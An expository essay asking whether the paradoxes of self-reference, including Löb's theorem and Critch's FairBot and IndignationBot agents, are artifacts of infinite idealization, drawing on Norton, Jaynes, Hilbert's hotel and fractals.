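# Are the paradoxes of self-reference artifacts of infinite idealization?

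## The paradoxes, and the suspicion that infinity causes them

Self-reference occurs when a sentence, a program or an agent refers to itself. Much of it is harmless. For example, "This sentence contains four words" is simply false, since it has five. But "This sentence is not true" leads to a contradiction whether we judge it true or untrue. Historians often credit this puzzle, the liar paradox, to the Greek philosopher Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC.

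In the twentieth century logicians turned such puzzles into theorems, most of them about what proof and computation cannot do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic* traces that development up to 1945. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, and Alan Turing that no program can predict the behaviour of all programs. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that a system of arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. These results and the liar are the main examples of what one can call self-reference pathologies: contradictions, impossibilities or strange behaviour that arise when a sentence, program or agent refers to itself.

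Textbooks usually state the paradoxes of self-reference for ideal reasoners. Proofs can be any length, computers never run out of time or memory, and every sentence is exactly true or exactly false. These assumptions are idealizations, meaning that they deliberately give a system properties no real system has. Idealizations can mislead, which raises the suspicion that the paradoxes come from the unlimited resources and would vanish for any reasoner that could exist.

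### Proofs, codes and sentences about themselves

A formal system consists of a language with a fixed stock of symbols, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, and the last sentence is the theorem. A proof can be very long, but it is always finite, and a machine can check it because checking only requires comparing symbols. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, in 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that several checking programs, some by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)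 records that one of these programs checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and a principle of induction. Its sentences are only about numbers, so Gödel gave every sentence a number so that they could also describe sentences. A crude version of the code assigns 11 to the symbol "0" and 12 to the symbol "=", so that "0=0" becomes 111211. A proof is a list of sentences, and it gets a number in the same way, with a further code for "new line". The claim that a certain text proves a certain sentence then becomes a claim about the digits of two numbers, which arithmetic can express. Logicians write □p for the arithmetical sentence that means "p has a proof". The proof can be of any length, so the number that codes it can be arbitrarily large.

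Giving each formula a code number lets a system make claims about its own sentences, but making a sentence about itself takes one more step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* centres on the purely mechanical operation of putting a number into the blank of a formula. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from putting x into formula number x has property P", and let b be its code number. Putting b into the blank gives B(b), which means that the sentence that results from putting b into formula number b has property P. Since formula number b is B(x), that sentence is B(b) itself.

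English allows the same trick: "has property P when preceded by its own quotation" has property P when preceded by its own quotation. *Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem* has a similar model sentence that uses substitution instead of quotation. The general result is the diagonal lemma. For every formula P(x) there is a sentence ψ such that the system proves "ψ if and only if ψ has property P". Strictly, ψ does not refer to itself, but it behaves mathematically as if it did (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Self-Reference and Paradox*, 2008). Programs can do the equivalent. A quine is a finite program that outputs its own complete source code, and any program can use the same technique to obtain its own text and compute with it.

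### The liar, the halting problem, Gödel and Löb

The liar is the sentence L, "L is not true". If L is true, then what it expresses holds, so L is not true. If L is not true, then what it expresses holds, so L is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for untrue, "not" turns a value v into 1 − v, so L needs a value with v = 1 − v. Such a value would be a fixed point of the rule, meaning a value that the rule maps to itself, but neither 0 nor 1 is one. (For "This sentence is true", both values are fixed points, so either can be assigned without contradiction.) Alfred Tarski turned the paradox into a theorem. If a system extends ordinary arithmetic and has a predicate "true" for which it proves, for every sentence s, "s if and only if s is true", then the system is inconsistent, because the diagonal lemma supplies a liar sentence for that predicate.

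**The halting problem.** Suppose a program H could take the text of any program, with its input, and always answer correctly whether that program eventually stops. We could then build a program D that obtains its own text, runs H on it, and does the opposite: it loops forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs forever". Either way H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist. H would have to handle, for example, a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that this program never stops, so running H on it once would settle the conjecture. The conjecture was still open in September 2026, when *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported a proof of a weaker variant.

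**Gödel's first theorem.** According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The example is a sentence G that the system T proves equivalent to "G has no proof in T". If T proved G, the proof would be a finite text that T could check, so T would also prove "G has a proof", which contradicts G. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, and since G is equivalent to the claim that it has no proof in T, G is true. If T proved that G is false, it would prove that G has a proof when it has none. To rule this out, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, but a few years later J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

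**Gödel's second theorem.** A consistent system T of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Let Con(T) be the sentence "T proves no contradiction". The first half of the argument about G is elementary enough for T to carry out, and Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, describes the proof of the second theorem as essentially a formalization of that half within T. T therefore proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T does not. So Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove the sentence "no proof in Peano arithmetic ends in 0 = 1". Stronger systems, such as the usual set theory, do prove that sentence, but they cannot prove the corresponding one about themselves.

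Löb's theorem says that if a system proves "if p is provable, then p", it already proves p. For example, let p be the statement that P and NP differ, which means roughly that some problems are slow to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic accepts that if it proves that P and NP differ, then they differ. But Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional only if it can prove that P and NP differ, a question that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* listed as open on 3 December 2026.

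Löb's short proof uses three facts about an ordinary system T. First, if T proves s, then T proves □s. Second, T proves that if □(s → t) and □s, then □t. Third, T proves □s → □□s. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "□ψ → p", that is, "if this sentence is provable, then p".

1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → p), and so, by the first two facts, □ψ → (□□ψ → □p).
2. By the third fact □ψ gives □□ψ, so T proves □ψ → □p.
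3. By assumption T proves □p → p. Together with step 2 this gives □ψ → p.
4. But "□ψ → p" is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
5. From □ψ and step 3, T proves p.

The sentence ψ resembles the older key sentence of Curry's paradox, "If this sentence is true then F". Reasoning much like the steps above proves F, whatever F is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to prove that Santa Claus exists. Replacing truth with provability blocks this result, because a system does not automatically prove "if p is provable then p" for every p. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that statement for a particular p only if it can also prove p.

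### Two agents that reason about themselves

Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. It also has consequences for behaviour, which make the question about infinity easier to state.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In the version that Andrew Critch uses in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 1*, a player who defects gains $1 and destroys $2 of the other's. Mutual cooperation leaves each with $2 and mutual defection leaves each with $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Having programs make the choice changes little by itself, as episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), on program equilibrium, explains. The crucial addition is that each program receives the other's source code when it runs and can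 use it to decide.

FairBot is a program for this game that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look stable, because both copies cooperate if there is a proof that they will and defect if there isn't. Nothing seems to rule out mutual defection, but that doesn't show that no proof exists or that the copies must defect.

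Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. Let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If p has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p holds. This is □p → p, and it follows from FairBot's source code alone, so the formal system proves it. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves p, and each copy finds the proof and cooperates. The sentence p seems similar to "This sentence is true", which can consistently be either true or false, with no reason to prefer either. But p is about provability rather than truth, so Löb's theorem settles its value.

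Critch's own invention, IndignationBot, goes wrong in a more striking way. It searches for a proof of the sentence "if IndignationBot cooperates, its opponent defects". If it finds one, it defects as a punishment; otherwise it cooperates. When its opponent is CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, there seems to be no such proof to find.

Critch's *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2* shows that IndignationBot defects against CooperateBot, although its few lines of code seem bound to make it cooperate. Let p now be "IndignationBot defects against CooperateBot", and suppose p has a proof. If p is true, "IndignationBot cooperates" is false, so "if IndignationBot cooperates, CooperateBot defects" is true, because in logic an "if … then" sentence with a false first half counts as true. A proof of p therefore extends, by one trivial step, to a proof of the sentence IndignationBot is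 searching for. IndignationBot finds that proof and defects, so p is true. This means □p → p is again provable, and p follows by Löb's theorem. The derivation used no fact about CooperateBot, so IndignationBot defects against every opponent.

### Critch's question

Nobody can build either agent, because a program that could always determine whether a given statement has a proof could also determine which programs stop. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Critch remarks that these agents are not even Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. They are abstract functions that satisfy certain conditions, and this had been Critch's biggest complaint about earlier work on them. A program that runs has to stop searching at some point, so the most it can do is cooperate if it finds a proof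 of at most k symbols, for some fixed k, and defect otherwise.

Does all the strangeness come from the imaginary agents' infinite resources? Critch offers two comparisons. Only an infinite set can be the same size as a part of itself. Hilbert's hotel, for example, has infinitely many rooms and can take another guest even when it is full. Similarly, a picture needs infinite precision, rather than finitely many pixels, to be a fractal with smaller copies of the whole inside it. Perhaps an infinite reasoner can likewise contain a model of itself, and reason about itself, more completely than any finite reasoner could.

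There is also a definite place where the FairBot argument seems to break. Let the program search only for proofs of up to 10^100 symbols, and write □_k p for "p has a proof of at most k symbols", with k equal to that number. The source code still yields □_k p → p: if a short enough proof exists, the program finds it and cooperates. Löb's theorem asks for more. It needs □p → p, where the proof may have any length, and this no longer follows, because the only proof of p might be longer than 10^100 symbols. In that case the search would end with nothing and the program would defect. So the theorem, as it stands, does not apply. (Critch did not leave it there, and in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* answered the question in the negative, with a version of Löb's theorem for agents with a limit on proof length.)

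A less technical form of the suspicion starts from the fact that people have only rough models of themselves. They may think about their own thinking, and perhaps about that, but they stop after a loop or two and get by. If the paradoxes affect only a reasoner with a perfect and complete model of itself, then neither people nor anyone who builds a machine need worry about them. Critch disagreed even before proving anything about limits. In Part 2, Critch suggests that formal systems are just the first self-reflective systems simple enough to prove theorems about, and expects an AI that could reason about its own source code to behave strangely too.

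### The argument in numbered steps

Set out in full, the case for blaming infinity runs as follows.

1. Real reasoners are finite. They have limited time, memory and precision.
2. The self-reference pathologies are results about unbounded reasoners.
3. Some features of infinite models hold in no finite case.
4. The self-reference pathologies are features of that kind.
5. So the pathologies have no bearing on real reasoners.

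Hardly anyone will dispute the first premise. The second is a fair description of how logicians usually present the subject, but the liar paradox complicates it. The liar involves no searching or computing, so limits on time and memory don't matter. If anything is unlimited there, it is precision, since every sentence has to be exactly true or exactly untrue. The third premise is mathematical, and one example is enough to establish it. No finite set, however large, is the same size as a proper part of itself.

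The dispute is mainly over premise 4. Premises 2 and 3 make it tempting but don't prove it. A result may not depend on unlimited resources even if its usual derivation assumes them. An oceanographer who calculates the tides for an ocean without friction has not shown that tides need a frictionless ocean. Hilbert's hotel shows that some oddities of infinite models disappear in every finite model, but it doesn't show which ones do. The step from 2 and 3 to 4 is an argument by analogy that, because one kind of strange behaviour found in an infinite setting disappears when the setting becomes finite, another kind does too.

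According to premise 4, the pathologies are "idealization artifacts", features of an idealized model that the finite systems it represents do not have, even approximately. Each pathology has to be checked separately, because the conclusion follows only if premise 4 holds for every pathology it covers, and the unlimited resource differs from one to the next. For the halting problem it is running time, and for Gödel and Löb it is the length of proofs. The test in each case is to restate the result with an explicit finite limit (a bounded version). The strange behaviour may then disappear or survive with little change. Or what was impossible may become possible but require large resources, in which case a good deal depends on how fast the required resources grow.

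## When a feature of an ideal model is an artifact

Deciding whether an infinite model misleads requires comparing it with finite ones, and it is easy to compare the wrong things. Other fields face the same problem. Physicists treat a litre of gas as if it had infinitely many molecules. Economists use models with a continuum of traders, and population geneticists assume infinite populations to neutralize the effects of chance (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Idealizations*). Philosophers of physics and statisticians have long argued over when to trust such models, and a test for the self-reference pathologies can borrow from both.

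### Limit properties and limit systems

In *Approximation and Idealization*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2012) distinguishes two things that scientists often conflate. An approximation is an inexact description of the system being studied. An idealization is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the first one inexactly. For example, a stone that falls through air with a small friction coefficient k has a speed of (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is close to gt when kt is small. With k = 0.1 per second, the speed after one second is about 9.3 metres per second, and gt gives 9.8. The formula gt is an approximation of the stone's speed, while a stone falling in a vacuum, for which gt is exactly right, is an idealization.

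Whether one system is a good substitute for another depends on the question. In Norton's example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how blocks stack, but not if we want to know how they float.

An idealization always yields an approximation, since we can keep the description and drop the second system, but an approximation doesn't always yield an idealization. For example, a colony of bacteria that keeps doubling approximately follows the law n(t) = n(0)e^(kt). The law is almost never exactly right, because the number of bacteria is always whole, but its relative error shrinks as the colony grows. An infinite colony would not provide a matching idealization, because the law would reduce to "infinity equals infinity" and no longer describe growth.

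The same failure can occur whenever we let the size of a system go to infinity. A limit property is the value that a quantity approaches as the systems grow. A limit system is an infinite system, which may have a different value for that quantity or may not exist. Norton shows this with the ratio of surface area to volume in three growing shapes. The first is a capsule, a cylinder of radius 1 and length a with half a sphere at each end. Its surface area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3. The second is an ellipsoid, a sphere of radius 1 stretched in one direction until its tips are a distance a from the centre. Its volume is 4πa/3 and its surface area approaches π²a, so the ratio approaches π²a ÷ (4πa/3) = 3π/4. The third is a sphere of radius r, whose ratio is 3/r.

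| Shape | Ratio at size 1 | Size 10 | Size 100 | Limit property | Limit system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule (size = a) | 2.571 | 2.118 | 2.013 | 2 | infinite cylinder, ratio 2 |
| Ellipsoid (size = a) | 3 | 2.367 | 2.356 | 3π/4 ≈ 2.356 | infinite cylinder, ratio 2 |
| Sphere (size = r) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 | none |

The sphere has no limit system because every point on an infinite sphere would have to be infinitely far from the centre, and there are no such points. As the ellipsoid lengthens, it turns into the infinite cylinder in the sense that any fixed stretch around its middle becomes as nearly cylindrical as you like. But its tapering ends lengthen too, so at every length the outermost 13 per cent of each half is less than half as thick as the middle. The infinite cylinder has no ends, so it lacks this taper and therefore has the wrong ratio.

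Reasoning from the infinite cylinder to long ellipsoids therefore gives a ratio of 2 when the right answer is about 2.36, and making the ellipsoid longer does not remove the error. For ellipsoids, the value 2 is an idealization artifact. (Norton would say that the cylinder is not an idealization of the ellipsoids. In the usual, looser sense of the word it is one, but a bad one.) But the same cylinder, with the same ratio, describes long capsules very well. So we cannot tell whether a feature is an artifact by studying the infinite model without also saying which finite systems it stands for.

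Infinite systems can also do things that no finite system does. Norton describes an endless row of equal masses, with a spring between each mass and the next. If x_n is the displacement of mass n, its acceleration is x_(n+1) − 2x_n + x_(n−1). If all the masses are at rest in their normal positions, a finite row will stay at rest forever, but an infinite row can start moving by itself. Let masses 1 and 2 both move according to (1/t)e^(−1/t) after time 0, so that their displacement, speed and every higher rate of change are zero at the start. The equation for mass 2 then determines how mass 3 must move, the equation for mass 3 determines how mass 4 must move, and so on without end in both directions. Every mass satisfies its equation, yet the row has started to move with nothing to set it off, which violates the conservation of energy. This construction fails in a finite row because the last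 mass has no further neighbour to push it.

Physicists who use infinite models of this kind add conditions, such as a bound on how far the masses can move, until the unwanted solutions disappear. Norton generalizes this practice into a rule that when finite and infinite systems conflict, the infinite model has to change.

### Are some infinite limits indispensable?

The philosopher Robert Batterman, author of *The Devil in the Details* (2002), thinks that some explanations require an infinite limit. Following every molecule in one system would not tell us why systems made of quite different materials behave in the same way. Taking a limit removes the details that make no difference and explains why they make none. The usual example is phase transitions such as boiling, where only a model with infinitely many particles has a perfectly sharp jump.

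Norton answers that the successful calculations use limit properties and never need a limit system. In a toy model, particles of type n = 1, 2, 3, … each produce a potential of (x/L)^(2n) at position x. The curve is smooth for every n, but as n grows it approaches a well with a flat floor and vertical walls at L and −L. At n = 100 it is already below a billionth at 0.9L and about 190 million at 1.1L. A well with vertical walls is then an excellent description of the curve, even though the curve's own walls are not vertical, and using this description doesn't require assuming that a particle of infinite type exists.

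In *Less is Different*, Jeremy Butterfield (2011) agrees with Batterman's side that the limit brings new behaviour, but denies that this makes the infinite system physically real. Butterfield argues that a weaker but still striking version of the behaviour occurs in large finite systems, and that this version is the real one. Butterfield has illustrated this with a dartboard. If half the board is red in one big patch, the chance of hitting red depends on who is throwing. If the red half is instead divided into many small spots spread over the board, the chance gets closer to one half for every thrower as the spots become smaller and more numerous. It is exactly one half for every thrower only with infinitely many spots, but the thrower's skill stops mattering much long before that.

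Batterman and Norton disagree partly about what an explanation is, but the question about self-reference does not depend on who is right. None of the three would dismiss a feature merely because its sharpest form needs infinity. The words "even approximately" in the definition of an artifact exclude many features. The wall's exact verticality is an artifact because no finite n produces it, but the fact that a particle can hardly get past L is not an artifact.

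Butterfield's reply leaves open how early the finite version appears. Behaviour can be present "before the limit" and still be out of reach of everything that exists. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows beyond every number, so it must pass 100 after finitely many terms, but that takes about 1.5 × 10^43 terms. A computer that had added a billion terms a second since the Big Bang would have reached a sum of only about 62.

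### Jaynes's rule: finite first

In *Probability Theory* (1995), the physicist E. T. Jaynes allows only finite sets and infinite sets that arise as well-defined limits of finite ones. In the draft chapter *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), he blames careless use of the infinite for most paradoxes in mathematics. His remedy is to do the arithmetic with a finite number n of terms, and only then let n grow.

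An old parlour trick shows what happens otherwise. It seems to prove that any infinite series, such as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, sums to any number you like, such as 7. Let s_n be the sum of the first n terms, with s_0 = 0. Then the n-th term equals (s_n − 7) − (s_(n−1) − 7). If you write the whole series this way, each bracket appears once with a plus and once with a minus, except for −(s_0 − 7), which is left over and equals 7. With n terms the mistake is obvious, because (s_n − 7) is also left over, and adding it to 7 gives the correct sum, s_n.

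Jaynes applies the same diagnosis to a dispute in probability theory. If a set of separate cases covers all the possibilities, the overall probability of an event is a weighted average of its probabilities in those cases, so it cannot be higher than all of them or lower than all of them. The statistician Bruno de Finetti named this property conglomerability. Some theorists hold that this seemingly obvious property can fail on infinite sets.

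Their standard example is a rectangular array of cells with M columns and N rows, from which we pick a cell at random and find the probability that its column number i is smaller than its row number j. With 4 columns and 6 rows, the condition holds in 14 of the 24 cells, so the probability is 7/12. If we calculate the probability separately for each column, we get 5/6, 4/6, 3/6 and 2/6. For each row, we get 0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1 and 1. Both lists average to 7/12.

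If the array is infinite in both directions, each column has only finitely many cells where i is at least as large as j and infinitely many where i is smaller. The probability that i is smaller than j therefore seems to be 1 in every column, which suggests an overall probability of 1. But each row has only finitely many cells where i is smaller than j, so the probability seems to be 0 in every row, which suggests an overall probability of 0. Any overall probability we choose falls outside the range for the columns or the range for the rows.

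Jaynes first does the count for finite M and N, where the answer depends on the ratio R = M/N. As the array grows, the probability approaches 1 − R/2 if R is at most 1, and 1/(2R) if R is at least 1. A large square array gives 1/2, one twice as tall as wide gives 3/4, and one twice as wide as tall gives 1/4. In a square array with 1,000 columns, the third column has probability 0.997, close to the 1 in the infinite argument, but column 900 has only 0.1, and the overall probability averages over all the columns. The infinite array has no ratio R, so it does not determine the probability.

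Some consistent theories of probability allow non-conglomerability, so people who accept it need not contradict themselves. But no finite array shows non-conglomerability or anything close to it, so for anyone whose arrays are finite, it is an artifact in the full sense.

### Which limit?

Jaynes's best-known opponents on this subject, the statisticians Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek, accept the main idea. In their reply to the chapter, *Critique of ET Jaynes's "Paradoxes of probability theory"* (1996), they write that infinity has practical justification "only when it can be interpreted as an idealized approximation of the finite". The quotation comes from Wallstrom (2007), who argues in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* that the two sides' real disagreement is about which limit to take.

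Their quarrel was about improper priors. A prior is the probability distribution a statistician uses before seeing any data. It is improper if its total is infinite instead of 1, for example because it gives equal weight to every number. In 1973 Dawid, Stone and Zidek showed that two natural ways of reasoning from such a prior usually give incompatible answers. Jaynes replied that the two calculations rest on different prior information, so the conflict between their answers is not a paradox. Both sides hold that a result from an improper prior makes sense only as the limit of results from proper ones.

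An example by Stone, which Wallstrom works through, shows why this isn't enough. Suppose we measure an unknown quantity θ with an instrument whose error is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The improper prior gives each value of θ the weight e^θ. Nobody would choose this prior in practice, but more realistic ones cause the same trouble in more complicated problems. To follow Jaynes's rule, we replace it with a sequence of proper priors, the n-th of which is a normal distribution with mean n and variance n. As n grows, these priors get closer to being proportional to e^θ near any fixed point. After a reading of x, the n-th prior gives the estimate n(x + 1)/(n + 1).

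If we hold x fixed and let n grow, the estimate approaches x + 1. Jaynes uses this kind of limit. But someone whose prior has n = 10,000 expects a reading of about 10,000, give or take 100. If the reading is 10,000, the estimate is exactly 10,000, and if it is 10,100, the estimate is 10,099.99. The estimate is therefore x to within a hundredth, not x + 1. The value x + 1 is nearly right for a reading close to 0, but that is a hundred standard deviations from the expected reading, and a larger n makes it even less likely. Stone therefore proposed a different limit, which must be a good approximation on average over the readings expected under the prior. In this example it gives x.

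In *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, Stone, Dawid and Zidek find a similar gap in one of their original examples. They offer to take a long series of increasingly large bets against anyone who trusts the answer they reject.

This is an important addition to Jaynes's rule. Jaynes already insisted on naming the sequence of finite cases, and the ratio R shows why. In Stone's example, both answers use the same sequence but still differ, because one holds the data fixed and the other lets the data grow as the prior predicts. I see no way to defend the fixed-data answer as a guide for a statistician working with a finite case, who would almost never be in the situation it describes. Wallstrom shows that Stone's kind of limit removes the inconsistency, but also finds that this limit appears not to exist for most of the problems in which the inconsistency arose.

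### From finite sets to finite reasoners

One participant in an online discussion of AI safety has applied Jaynes's rule to reasoning itself. Theorists usually let an agent compute for any finite number of steps, with no fixed maximum. The participant argues that a number without a maximum is in effect infinite, that two such agents cannot reason fully about each other, and that theorists get paradoxical theorems that make their work harder than necessary. On this view, theorists should start instead with a fixed amount of time and memory, which is all any real reasoner has, and treat the unlimited case as a limit, just as Jaynes starts with finite data.

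This is sound advice on method, but the evidence does not yet support it as an explanation of the paradoxes. Jaynes removed the contradiction in the infinite array by counting the cells for finite M and N, not just by remarking that real arrays are finite. The halting problem and Löb's theorem need their own calculations.

The argument also fails to distinguish "no maximum" from "infinite". Hilbert's hotel needs infinitely many rooms at once. The ideal reasoner in Gödel's theorem has no limit on the length of its proofs, but each proof is finite. Similarly, a program that stops has run for a finite number of steps.

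Saying that both agents are finite doesn't settle much either. Suppose one program has m steps in which to predict another, which may run for n steps. If m is much larger than n, the first program can predict the second by running it, but if m is smaller than n, it can't do this. As with the array, the answer may depend on the relation between the two bounds.

### Four possible outcomes

To test whether a self-reference pathology is an artifact, we restate it with an explicit limit n and see what happens to the strange behaviour. If there are several limits, the restatement has to say how they are related. It should also allow for approximate versions of the behaviour. Otherwise, any sudden jump in the ideal model would count as an artifact just because the bounded version changes continuously, however steeply. The test has four possible outcomes.

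1. The result fails for every n. A row of masses and springs that starts moving by itself is an example, since no finite row does so.
2. The result holds for every n. Someone who walks once around a circle turns through 360 degrees in total, and the same is true of a walk around any convex polygon, whatever its number of corners.
3. The result holds only above some size. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … passes 100, but only after about 1.5 × 10^43 terms.
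4. The impossibility becomes a cost that grows with n. Nobody can finish trying every combination of a lock with infinitely many dials. With n dials of ten digits each, it takes at most 10^n tries.

Only the first outcome makes the result an artifact outright. The second means that the result doesn't depend on infinity. With the third, whether the result is an artifact depends on which side of the threshold real systems fall, so a proof that a threshold exists is of limited use without an estimate of where it lies.

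In the fourth outcome, both sides are partly right. The strict impossibility disappears, as those who blamed infinity claimed, but the resources needed may grow so fast that little is gained. At one try per second, a lock with four dials takes less than three hours to open, and a lock with ten dials can take more than 300 years. If the time were only one second per dial, both locks would open within ten seconds.

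## Infinite sets and fractals: wholes that contain copies of themselves

In both Hilbert's hotel and fractals, the whole matches one of its proper parts, meaning a part that leaves something out. Critch's comparison suggests that a reasoner with complete self-knowledge would also match a proper part of itself.

### Hilbert's hotel

The German mathematician David Hilbert used the hotel as an example in a lecture course in the winter of 1924–25 but never published it. It became better known only in 1947, through a popular book by the physicist George Gamow (Kragh, *The True (?) Story of Hilbert's Infinite Hotel*, 2014). When someone new arrives at the full hotel, the manager asks every guest to move to the next room up, which frees room 1. To fit infinitely many new guests at once, the manager asks the guest in each room n to move to room 2n, which frees all the odd-numbered rooms.

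The rule "n goes to n + 1" pairs the rooms one to one with the rooms from 2 upwards, so the set of all rooms is the same size as the set without room 1. The mathematician Richard Dedekind used this property to define an infinite set as one whose members can be paired one to one with the members of a proper part of it.

In a hotel with N rooms, the guest in room N has no next room. No cleverer rule helps, because of the pigeonhole principle: if N + 1 guests go into N rooms, at least two of them must share. (If every room had at most one guest, there would be at most N guests.)

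Whether a full hotel has ten rooms or ten million, moving every guest to the next room leaves one person without a bed. If the guests move one after another and each move takes a minute, the moves in a hotel with a million rooms take almost two years, but someone is in the corridor the whole time. Because the trick fails for every finite number of rooms, the spare room in a full hotel is an artifact of infinite idealization. Hilbert would probably have agreed. He admired the theory of infinite sets, but Kragh reports that he ended the same lectures by denying that the infinite has any role in the real world.

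### The Koch curve

The Koch curve starts as a line segment. Replacing the middle third with the other two sides of an equilateral triangle gives four segments, each a third as long as the original. The same step is then repeated on every new segment, forever. The finished curve is self-similar because it consists of four copies of itself, each at one-third scale.

The Koch curve's dimension is not a whole number. A square cut into copies at one-third scale yields 9, or 3², and a cube yields 27, or 3³. In each case the exponent is the dimension. The Koch curve yields 4 copies, so its dimension D satisfies 3^D = 4, which gives D = log 4 / log 3, or about 1.26.

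After n rounds of drawing, the curve has 4^n segments, each 1/3^n as long as the original line. It consists of four smaller copies of the curve after n − 1 rounds. Each copy has a quarter as many segments as the whole, so the pigeonhole principle rules out an exact match between a copy and the whole, as it does in the hotel.

Unlike the hotel, the Koch curve has a good finite approximation. A picture W pixels wide can show n rounds if the smallest segments, which are W/3^n pixels long, are at least one pixel long.

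| Width of the picture | Rounds it can show | Length of the curve ÷ width |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pixels | 6 | 5.6 |
| 3,840 pixels (a 4K screen) | 7 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 pixels | 12 | 32 |
| 10^10 pixels (one metre, with pixels the size of an atom) | 20 | 315 |

Each further round requires a picture three times as wide, so the number of levels grows very slowly, but viewers don't need many. Butterfield observes that a film studio only has to continue until the sharpest-eyed viewer can no longer tell the picture from a fractal, and that people with worse eyesight see a fractal sooner. The dimension, unlike exact self-similarity, is not an artifact of the infinite idealization. If we cover the finite curve with small boxes, we need about four times as many when the boxes are a third as wide, provided that they are still larger than the smallest segments. The number 1.26 therefore describes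 the curve well at scales between the size of its smallest segments and the size of the whole.

### How many levels does nature have?

Physicists have reported fractals in clusters of particles, porous rocks, cracks and many other things. *Scaling Range and Cutoffs in Empirical Fractals* (Malcai, Lidar and colleagues) collected 96 measurements from papers in the *Physical Review* journals between 1990 and 1996. Most covered between half an order of magnitude and two, so the largest scale was between 3 and 100 times the smallest. *The Limited Scaling Range of Empirical Fractals* (Avnir, Biham and colleagues) puts the centre of the distribution at 1.3 orders, a factor of 20. It equates one order of magnitude with about two rounds of the Koch curve, so the typical natural fractal in the survey covered a range equivalent to fewer than three rounds.

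Atoms or other building blocks set the lower cutoff. The upper cutoff is at most the size of the object, but other limits usually make it much smaller. Malcai and colleagues studied atoms that land on a metal surface and join into branching clusters. A cluster can grow only until it meets its neighbours, and the distance between neighbours is inversely proportional to the sixth root of the rate at which the beam delivers atoms. Clusters ten times as wide therefore need a beam a million times weaker and an experiment a million times as long. During that time, atoms slide along the edges of the clusters and smooth out the finest branches.

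Benoit Mandelbrot, who coined the word "fractal", objected that the survey counted hasty claims when it should have looked at the best work. His letter *Is Nature Fractal?*, published in *Science* in February 1998, cited metal fractures that are fractal over five orders of magnitude and data transmission errors that are fractal over seven to nine. Avnir and colleagues replied that such cases are very rare, and that a record in time, unlike an object in space, can be as long as one likes. They also pointed out that the coastline measurements behind Mandelbrot's question "How long is the coast of Britain?" spanned about 1.3 orders on average.

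The survey probably understates the range of scales that natural fractals can span. It included only papers with "fractal" in the title or abstract, and Butterfield mentions experiments on glassy materials, covering thirteen orders of magnitude, that avoided the word. But even thirteen orders would allow only 27 rounds of the Koch curve's construction. Exact fractals in nature seem to have fewer levels. In *Emergence of fractal geometries in the evolution of a metabolic enzyme*, Sendker, Lo and colleagues (2024) describe a bacterial protein they discovered that assembles itself into Sierpiński triangles, in which three copies of a triangle surround a triangular hole. They determined the structure of the first three levels, with 6, 18 and 54 protein units. Larger assemblies formed in concentrated solutions, but the team could not establish that these were fractal.

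*Fractal geometry is not the geometry of nature* (1994) argues that natural objects have no fractal structure, and that fractals are at most a useful rough approximation. Butterfield agrees that fractals do not describe natural objects with complete accuracy, but thinks that they often describe them accurately enough. Whether the description is accurate enough is the relevant question for deciding what counts as an artifact.

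### The perfect map of England

An old thought experiment connects these figures to self-knowledge. In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, the American philosopher Josiah Royce imagines a perfect map of England drawn on the ground somewhere in England. Since the map is part of England, it has to include a map of itself, which has to include another, and so on. If there were a last map, the original would not be perfect.

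If the maps are made of real materials, the series ends after a few steps. England is about 600 kilometres long, so at a scale of 1 to 10,000 the map is 60 metres long. The map of the map is 6 millimetres long, the next is less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and the one after that would be smaller than an atom.

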